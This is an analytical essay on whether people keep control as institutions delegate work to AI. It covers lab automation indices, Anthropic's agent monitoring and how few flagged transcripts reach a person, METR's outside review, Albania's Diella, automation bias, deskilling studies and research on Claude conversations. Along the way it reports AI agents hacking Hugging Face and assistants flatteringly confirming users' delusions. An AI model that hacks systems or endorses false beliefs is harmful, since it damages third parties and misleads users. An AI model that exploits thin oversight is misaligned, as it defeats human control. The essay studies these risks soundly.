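*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups large AI models with markets, bureaucracies and print. A market price compresses what many buyers and sellers know into one figure, and a language model produces a similarly selective summary of what people have written. Such summaries can have effects that nobody chose. For example, central banks reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instability that led to the 2008 crisis was building.

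If people have lived for centuries with systems that nobody fully controls, AI may be only the latest of them. Mowshowitz thinks existing systems are often terrible at satisfying people's preferences, and that societies get by because they have so much surplus to waste. On that view, Kulveit and colleagues seem too generous when they start from the premise that these systems mostly produce what people want.

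Markets and bureaucracies have always worked through people. Farrell and colleagues stress that they depend on individuals who can perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. People also had to make a sustained effort to bring earlier technologies under control, with inventions such as libel law and deposit insurance. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could take over the role of individuals too, and so weaken the people who would have to make a similar effort to control AI.

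In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues did not think this was close. They argued that large models were no more like intelligent agents than library catalogues were, and that larger models would be no different. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 assigned each other tasks and took over one another's projects, which library catalogues can't do. The comparison with markets still explains how AI can influence a society without wanting anything, but it is now a weaker reason to think that AI can't replace the people who make decisions.

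### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. All the feedback in their scenario reinforces the trend. Jedlička regards this as technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. People also react to what they expect. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, which makes even a sound bank fail. People who expect to lose their influence might similarly organise long before AI could make them unnecessary.

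Jedlička is right that resistance deserves a place in the scenario, although Kulveit and colleagues do say why it might fail. In their account, companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion, and a state with good enough AI could predict unrest and stop it early. They also believe that people can still intervene. Neither side estimates how strong resistance would be compared with the gains from delegating to AI. Jedlička doesn't present resistance as reassuring, since it could take the form of major social conflict.

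Resistance matters most to the claim that the loss would be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Competition may explain the first, but the second is a much stronger claim. After both insurance companies have delegated, a new law could still oblige them to put people back in charge of insurance claims, as long as some people still know how to assess them.

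## Are people still running the institutions that use AI?

If competition pushes institutions to hand their work to AI, AI laboratories should be among the first to do it. They have the most capable systems, the staff who understand them best, and close competitors. They also publish figures on how much of their work they have handed over, although nearly all of these figures are self-reported.

### AI laboratories

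In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of the share of its AI research and development done by its Claude models. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, running from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and builds, tests and deploys the solution with no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above. Anthropic put none of the work it measured at AL5.

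A system can lead a task in this sense without helping to decide what the task is for. A researcher who asks for a faster training program and lets Claude work out the details still sets the goal. So the index measures how much work people have handed over. The measure is rough because Anthropic's own models did the rating from Slack messages and other internal records, and they may have missed decisions people made in unrecorded conversations.

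In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern", which does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, but added that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that a person had still needed to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. The remark about priorities is probably true, but it leaves out how people set them. If a research director picks next month's experiments from a list that a model drew up, the director still makes the choice, but the model controls which options are on the list.

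A similar question applies to how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Machines therefore choose which one in 2,000 flagged transcripts a person will read, using rules that people wrote. This is a sensible use of scarce attention if those 50 are the worst cases, but the published figures can't show whether they are.

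Human attention seems to be scarce. In an internal study that Anthropic published in October, agents began working more hours than its employees in March 2026, and by August the agents that individual employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. Yet the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. One engineer, quoted in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

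People can still redirect an agent that waits for an answer, so the 80% figure is fairly good evidence that they hold a real veto. But waiting also slows work, and the longer agents wait, the more reason people have to let them proceed without asking. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June, human review of code had become the constraint on Anthropic's output.

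### What an outside investigator could see

METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, had much better access to Anthropic than any outsider before it. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that they attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. Staff told them that AI contributes to research mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

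That supports the picture of people in charge of very busy assistants. But METR's account of who contributes what, which matters most here, relied partly on what employees had told it, and METR had good reason to distrust their impressions. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

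Readers can check little of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

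The problem extends beyond one company. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures that would help, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people. They also want to know whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps pace with its speed. None of Anthropic's published percentages measures this.

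### Firms

Delegation is less common outside the laboratories, but it is spreading quickly. The consulting firm McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%.

Businesses that build AI into their own software mostly use it to automate tasks. Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface, often amounting to "full task delegation", according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025). By contrast, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that people who typed to Claude directly used it to support their own work in just over half of conversations, though neither figure measures who makes the decisions.

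More output has also meant more to review. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 software developers whose output doubled with AI, but people still had to review it. Some firms have responded by requiring more senior reviewers. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more experienced colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. This keeps a competent person in charge of approval, provided the senior engineers have time to read the changes.

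In November, Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. Head Topics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports that employees had lost jobs to AI automation in only two of the firms, though about two-thirds were hiring less because of AI and ten were hiring more. Five firms had dismissed employees for refusing to use AI. The managers of those five firms could presumably stop using the software, but their staff couldn't refuse and keep their jobs. A firm can keep full control of its AI while many of the people in it have no say over how they work. These customers all agreed to talk to their supplier, so the sample probably leans towards firms that are happy with the results.

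### Albania's AI minister

The best-known case in government is Diella, which began as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the state's online portal. Prime Minister Edi Rama made it "minister of state for artificial intelligence" in a cabinet that parliament ratified on 18 September 2025. Its task was to intervene in public procurement, a persistent source of corruption. The government played parliament a recorded speech in which Diella's avatar, in traditional dress, promised decisions free of favouritism.

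A year later it was still unclear what Diella did in public tenders. The head of the Public Procurement Agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development", and officials had barely finished writing the technical specifications. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) says the minister has no staff, building or budget. AKSHI, the state agency for the information society, developed Diella and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Prosecutors suspect AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group but have no indication that anyone used Diella to do it. In November 2026 Diella presented a reform of centralised procurement in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

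On this record, Diella has a title but has so far made no visible decisions, the reverse of the planning committee's software. An expert in Tirana called it a standard electronic service with a human face and a name. If it begins to award contracts, Weber would advise looking at who controls it, which is currently the agency under investigation. The opposition has asked the Constitutional Court who would answer for its decisions.

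A less publicized Albanian project may matter more. In September, Rama announced that the government had begun testing AI modules in the legal departments of the public administration and planned to extend them to every level, according to the Bulgarian report *Албания подготвя национална програма за изкуствен интелект*. A tool that drafts legal opinions across the civil service could influence far more decisions than a virtual minister, and parliament doesn't have to ratify it.

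### Legislators, judges and ministries

Most of the documented cases elsewhere involve advice. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, said in 2025 that he often consulted ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. In Colombia in 2023, Judge Juan Manuel Padilla asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child had to pay for therapy and quoted its answer in his ruling, along with his own legal grounds. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots in 2024 whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping". He reported the answers in a separate opinion, but they did not affect who won because the court had decided the case on another ground. All three men could ignore the answers they received.

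In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the city councillor Ramiro Rosário had ChatGPT write an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters, the Associated Press reported in 2023. He presented the text without changing a word or telling his 35 colleagues where it came from, and the council passed it unanimously. Nobody on the council seems to have lost a say over water meters, since Rosário chose the ordinance's aim and any councillor could have objected to a clause. But because his colleagues didn't know ChatGPT had written the text, they lacked a reason to read it more carefully than usual.

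We know about these cases mostly because the users disclosed them, so they can't show how common the practice is. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) claim that government agencies increasingly rely on AI to generate, interpret and execute policy, while the law on delegation still assumes human officials. Their argument is largely conceptual, and they don't measure how much agencies rely on AI.

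Public consultations are a clearer example of routine use. In 2025 the British government announced that a tool named Consult had sorted over 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results nearly identical to those of officials. A developer of government AI tools who writes as benjosaur argues in *Does the human still make the decision?* that this sorting is more than clerical work, because deciding what a reply is mainly about involves judgement and discards information. On this account, the resulting themes limit which policies look reasonable when a minister makes the "final" decision.

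The argument proves less than it first seems, because ministers have never read two thousand letters themselves, and two civil servants would also sort them differently. benjosaur concedes that a different outcome in one case isn't evidence of lost human influence. The evidence would have to be a shift in the whole range of outcomes. If every ministry uses the same tool, its tendencies affect every consultation in the same direction, whereas the quirks of forty officials partly cancel out.

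### What does a human reviewer add?

In all these institutions, a person usually approves what the AI produces. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined whether that improves the result. It drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people working alone, AI alone and the two together.

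People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The results depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, so the people's corrections made the AI's answers less accurate. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task can apparently also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it often overrule it when it is right.

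The experiments predate most current systems, and only about one in ten comparisons involved creating something, where the results were significantly better. But the pattern has also appeared with a large language model. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Perhaps the doctors gained so little from GPT-4 because they didn't know when to defer to it or how to prompt it.

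If AI keeps improving, people will use results like these to argue for removing the human reviewer. The results support that argument only for questions with a right answer, such as whether a hotel review is fake. There is no right answer to whether a town should give up a car park to save its last shops. A reviewer who makes verdicts slightly less accurate may still be the person who brings the town's wishes into the decision. The experiments measured accuracy but did not measure this influence.

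People who review a machine's output often accept it without the checking it needs. This tendency, called automation bias, is common even among people who have been warned. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. In another study, students followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. Speed makes the problem worse. During an eight-month study at a US technology company, productivity surged with generative AI, but workers also became fatigued and made weaker decisions.

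### Oversight on paper

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require governments to keep a person involved. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

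If he is right, the policies are harmful as well as ineffective. An agency that wants to use a flawed tool can point to the official who is supposed to catch its errors. This makes the tool seem legitimate and harder to object to, even though the check doesn't work. The official also becomes a convenient person to blame when the tool makes mistakes.

Aviation is the obvious counterexample, because it shows that people can supervise machines well. Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and after some disasters the industry learned to teach them how each mode can fail and have them fly by hand from time to time. But this took years of accidents, dedicated training and a job in which the supervisors' own lives depend on their supervision. Few benefits offices have anything comparable. Green's case is best read as a challenge to show that a particular reviewer, with a particular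 workload, catches errors, and it doesn't imply that nobody could.

### Why people stop checking

Reviewers may stop checking because they are careless or tired, but a careful person can also do so for good reasons. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how users settle into habits. The model has five strategies:

- reflective augmentation, in which the user treats the output as a prompt for scrutiny and adopts a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasons for it;
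- collaborative synthesis, in which user and system revise a draft in turns;
- supervisory verification, in which the user audits the output before using it;
- selective offloading, in which the user checks only when the stakes are high;
- instrumental delegation, in which the user accepts the output by default.

After each use, three signals affect what the user does next: how competent the system seems (τ), how noticeable its errors were (ε) and how burdensome checking was (κ). Hila writes the next strategy as

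s(t + 1) = f(s(t), z(t), h(t), ω),

where s(t) is the current strategy, z(t) stands for the three signals, h(t) is the user's history with the system, and ω describes what kind of user she is. Someone who mainly wants to understand things will delegate more as her trust grows, then pull back when she discovers a pattern of errors. Someone who starts out distrustful goes on auditing whatever matters most. But a user who mainly wants to get through the work tends to end in default acceptance, which Hila calls "throughput lock-in".

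The lock-in sustains itself because one of the signals that should correct the user's behaviour depends on that behaviour. A user who doesn't check finds few errors, so ε stays low and her trust stays high. Fluent prose makes this worse. Bad writing in a junior colleague's draft warns the reader, but an AI system can make work look careful when it isn't.

Hila then argues that habits which suit each person can add up to a prisoner's dilemma. A hypothetical office shows how. Suppose checking a draft takes an officer 20 minutes and would catch any error, and that one draft in 50 contains one. An error that gets through costs her 10 hours of rework, and costs the colleagues who rely on her draft another 40 hours between them. On average, then, an unchecked draft costs her 12 minutes and her colleagues 48. Since they all do the same work, she also bears 48 minutes of the cost of their errors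 for each draft she handles, if they don't check either. The table gives her average loss per draft:

| | Colleagues check | Colleagues don't check |
|---|---|---|
| She checks | 20 minutes | 68 minutes |
| She doesn't check | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |

Each officer saves eight minutes a draft by not checking, whatever the others do. So none of them checks, and they all lose 60 minutes a draft when they could have lost 20. None of them is lazy or mistaken about the system. If it had made an error in one draft in ten, each officer would have lost an hour by not checking, so she would have kept checking for her own sake. At one error in 50 drafts, checking is a poor use of her own time, even though the errors still waste a great deal of the office's time.

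This extends Aghion and Tirole's result, in which a principal gains less from informing herself as her agent gets better. Their principal bears the consequences of her own choice, so her ignorance may be efficient. In the office, some of the consequences fall on other people, and the officers check less than they would want everyone to. Hila thinks shared standards and institutional norms can change this. In the example, any penalty worse than losing eight minutes would be enough, if a manager could tell who had checked.

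Hila's model is theoretical. It proposes plausible types of user and paths they might follow, but doesn't estimate how many people follow each path. It therefore explains how an office could drift into accepting AI output by default, but doesn't show that offices have done so. The model also fits some work better than others. A programmer whose own code crashes the next morning suffers most of the consequences and has a strong reason to check it, while an official whose errors affect strangers has much less reason to check.

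### Could people still take the work back?

Of the powers to understand, override and dismiss a delegate, the power to override looks strongest in the AI labs. Agents wait for answers and monitors block actions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The pause shows that people can stop the work even when doing so is a considerable sacrifice. But it came after the attack, which illustrates Wiener's problem that a veto can arrive late.

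People's understanding of what AI does is weaker. People at Anthropic see about 50 flagged transcripts a week from tens of thousands of agents. Its researchers, like METR's, are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up their own work. In government, the judge who asked about a trampoline understood the answer well enough, but an official who reads an AI tool's list of themes from a consultation may have no idea what the tool left out unless somebody has compared the list with the replies.

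Institutions differ most in how easily they could dismiss their AI. Albania could retire Diella tomorrow and its procurement would continue as before. Many large firms could probably drop their agents too, since most companies report no effect on earnings. Anthropic would find it much harder. It reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its engineers could surely write code themselves again, but they would be slow, and rivals would still be using AI. The company is also recruiting fewer of the people who would learn to do the work by hand. Junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, although the company has tripled in size in a year and total technical hiring grew.

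On the available evidence, people still run these institutions, in the sense that they set the aims and can halt the work. Most of that evidence is self-reported. Anthropic's models graded Anthropic's delegation, McKinsey asked companies about their own progress, and politicians and judges chose what to disclose. METR conducted the only substantial outside investigation of a laboratory's research among these sources, and it relied partly on staff interviews. None of the sources reports a trial in which an organisation planted errors to see whether its reviewers would notice, or worked for a month without its AI systems.

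## What happens to people's own judgement when AI does the thinking?

Researchers have planted errors in the AI advice given to individuals, and have tested how well people work without AI after using it. The results matter for institutions too, because anyone who overrides or dismisses an AI system has to rely on their own judgement.

### Planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In one well-known example of this kind of puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the 359 people in the first experiment, 121 worked alone and the rest could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and argue confidently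 for the obvious wrong answer to the others.

People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who could consult the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it had the right answer and 31.5% of those where it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it about four times in five. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

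Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one task, such as a sum, and keeps reasoning for herself. They randomly chose who had the chatbot and which of its answers were wrong, so the experiment supports the causal claim that the wrong answers made people less accurate.

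This is weaker evidence about what people were thinking. Shaw and Nave count anyone who repeated a wrong answer as having surrendered. But people working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot always argued for the most tempting mistake. Some people would have made that mistake anyway, and others may have checked the chatbot's reasoning and found it convincing. The drop of 14 percentage points is therefore a better measure of the harm than the four-in-five figure. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't consult it, the drop was about 27 points on the puzzles where they did.

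In another of the experiments, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, while a group without payment or feedback rejected 20%. Since the first group got both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Few offices could give feedback this quickly, because a bad planning decision may take years to show.

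In a summary from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. One set of puzzles can't establish that, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time is unusual. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

### Taking the system away

These experiments measured people's answers while they had the chatbot available, so they can't show whether using it weakens a person's ability later. Some of the most direct evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could become cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen as she works.

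The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648. The drop may reflect a loss of skill, but doctors and patients were not randomly assigned, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

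A newer Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The table gives the share in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
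| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything between a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to roughly 31%.

The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures during the months when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. Their study can't confirm this, because every doctor went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group. On average, the less experienced doctors performed their last-phase procedures about 17 months after their first-phase ones, so ordinary practice could have hidden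 a loss of skill.

AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. To settle the matter, a trial would have to assign doctors at random to months with or without AI and then test them all without it, which none of these studies did.

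### Beliefs, values and actions

People also ask AI questions that have no right answer, such as whether to leave a partner or how to reply to a brother. *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud, examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions conflict with those values.

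They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the wildlife. Or it might write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Situational disempowerment differs from losing influence over outcomes. A deluded dictator is situationally disempowered but still in charge, while a prisoner may see her position clearly and act on her values within it. The two can also happen together. If a resident sends the council a comment that doesn't express her view, she uses her influence to support a different one.

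To protect privacy, Claude models read the conversations. One model discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. On a test set that people had also rated, over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a lenient check on a four-level scale, since it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one.

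About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, and under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

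The false beliefs usually began as users' own suspicions, which Claude endorsed with words like "CONFIRMED" and users then built on. Other users asked whether a partner was manipulative and got a verdict. Some asked for romantic messages 50 or 100 times in one conversation. Claude gave them exact wording and advised them to wait three or four hours before sending it, and they apparently sent what it wrote. Most of these people actively asked for such help, so the familiar picture of a machine manipulating an unwilling person doesn't fit well.

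The ratings describe what could happen, because Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation and mostly couldn't see what the user did next. A message Claude scripted, for example, may express exactly what its sender meant. Signs that a user had come to hold a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%, as when people regretted sending a message Claude had drafted and wrote "it wasn't me". These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to come back and tell the chatbot. The study also has no comparison group. Someone who took a suspicion to a friend or an online forum instead might have found just as much encouragement, so the figures can't show that Claude left people's judgement worse than it would have been without it.

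Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise was too gradual for their release to explain all of it. A shift towards personal subjects doesn't explain all of it either, because rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Better models may also have given people fewer plain mistakes to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

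Users approved of the flagged conversations more often than of conversations in general. Approval was well below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average where they had apparently adopted a false belief. This makes sense, since people can notice a message they regret but not a belief they don't know is false. A company that trains its models on users' approval could therefore encourage the problem without intending to. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a scoring model of the kind companies use in training. On 360 invented prompts, picking the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were.

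### Do assistants leave people a real choice?

*HumanAgencyBench* tests AI assistants rather than their users. It put 3,000 simulated requests to 25 models and scored six kinds of behaviour, such as asking clarifying questions, correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a puzzling statistical result without having it explained directly. One model replied with guiding questions and an experiment to try, and scored ten out of ten, while another explained the answer and scored zero.

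The models generally gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding "value manipulation". In those tests, the user has an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, like money. A model scores badly if it steers the user towards the conventional option.

People could reasonably disagree with that scoring, since a good friend might also question giving up money for a palindrome. The benchmark's creators accept that their criteria are debatable and advise against treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. Other language models did most of the scoring, and nobody measured whether a high-scoring assistant leaves real people better able to shape their lives. The tested models are now old, but the more capable ones weren't consistently better, so there is no strong reason to assume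 that newer models have solved the problem.

Even a helpful assistant may leave someone with only the appearance of a choice. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions, such as emigrating, that transform a person's life, can't be reversed, and leave her aware of the alternatives she gave up. One concern raised in 2026 is an "illusion of opting", in which AI presents people with what looks like a consequential choice while weakening the abilities they need to make one.

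Suppose a school leaver asks what she should study, and an assistant offers three courses that match her grades. Nobody forces her to take any of them, but she may never have worked out what she wants from her life or found out what else she could have done. This is agenda control over one person, because the assistant chooses which options she considers. She may also gradually lose the ability to come up with options herself. The harm would be worst for poor people, who have the fewest resources to recover from a bad choice.

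The argument is conceptual, and its strength depends on what the assistant replaces. The school leaver may lose a great deal if she would otherwise have spent months talking to teachers and relatives, but three suggestions are an improvement if she would have taken the first course she heard of.

### Is a lost skill a lost power?

A person can lose a skill without losing anything that matters to her. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where she wants because she has GPS. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if she needed it to see her situation accurately, judge it by her own values or act on those values.

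In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a reliable tool can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, much as other people recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers say that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. If an AI assistant is like Otto's notebook, someone who consults it may be using her own judgement in an extended form.

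Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind partly because he accepts whatever it contains without a second thought. Shaw and Nave would see the same acceptance of a chatbot's answer as surrender. The difference may lie in where the content came from. Otto had already accepted the information when he wrote it down, but a woman who asks an assistant whether her partner is manipulative gets a judgement she has never examined. Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that such past acceptance was essential, but without it, Otto's reliance on his notebook is hard to distinguish from trust in a stranger.

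Otto's notebook also stays as he left it, while the company that owns an AI assistant can change how it answers overnight and may profit if people use it more. Anyone else who could rewrite Otto's notebook would have considerable power over where he went.

Defenders of the extended mind can rightly reply that people rely on GPS, which also belongs to others, without giving its owners control of their lives. But a traveller soon finds out if GPS has led her to the wrong town, whereas she may never find out that an assistant has changed her idea of what a good marriage is. Losing a skill therefore seems to reduce a person's power mainly when she used that skill to check the tool or do without it. A navigator who can't read the stars can still check her position against the coastline. But a doctor who could no longer find adenomas unaided couldn't tell when the AI had missed one, and her hospital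 would find it hard to stop using the AI.

### From one person to a group

Advice can make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group's decisions less accurate. Suppose nine members of a planning committee can each tell whether a site will flood 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 90% of the time, because the mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all start following the same AI adviser, which is right 80% of the time, each member becomes more accurate, but the committee's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% because everyone now makes the same mistakes.

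Real committees have less to lose, because members who read the same reports already tend to make the same mistakes. An adviser that was right 95% of the time would improve even the independent committee. But if all nine members get their ideas about the high street from one system, its accuracy doesn't make up for the views that nobody raises.

A group also needs someone who will object. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers. If each of the nine members independently had that chance of spotting an error, at least one would spot it 87% of the time. If each had a 5% chance, that would fall to 37%. A committee can therefore catch an error even when most of its members defer to the AI, as long as whoever spots it speaks up. But AI advice may discourage people from voicing doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness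 to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this happens even when the advice is wrong and people have a financial incentive to be accurate.

There is little direct evidence that individual effects add up in this way. *Who's in Charge?* cites two 2024 studies, by Anderson and colleagues and by Padmakumar and He, which found that AI help can make people's work more alike. It also cites Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the resulting texts. These findings make correlated judgement plausible, but they concern what individuals produce. They don't show that a committee or an electorate made different decisions, or that fewer of its members objected.

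The conversations with Claude point to a different danger. An assistant that confirms what each user already believes would push people's views apart. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that flattering AI made people less willing to repair a conflict. Two councillors who each asked an assistant about their quarrel over the old dairy might both come back more certain that they were right. Their committee would have plenty of objections but might find it harder to reach a decision.

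## Must decisions that bind people be made and answered for by people?

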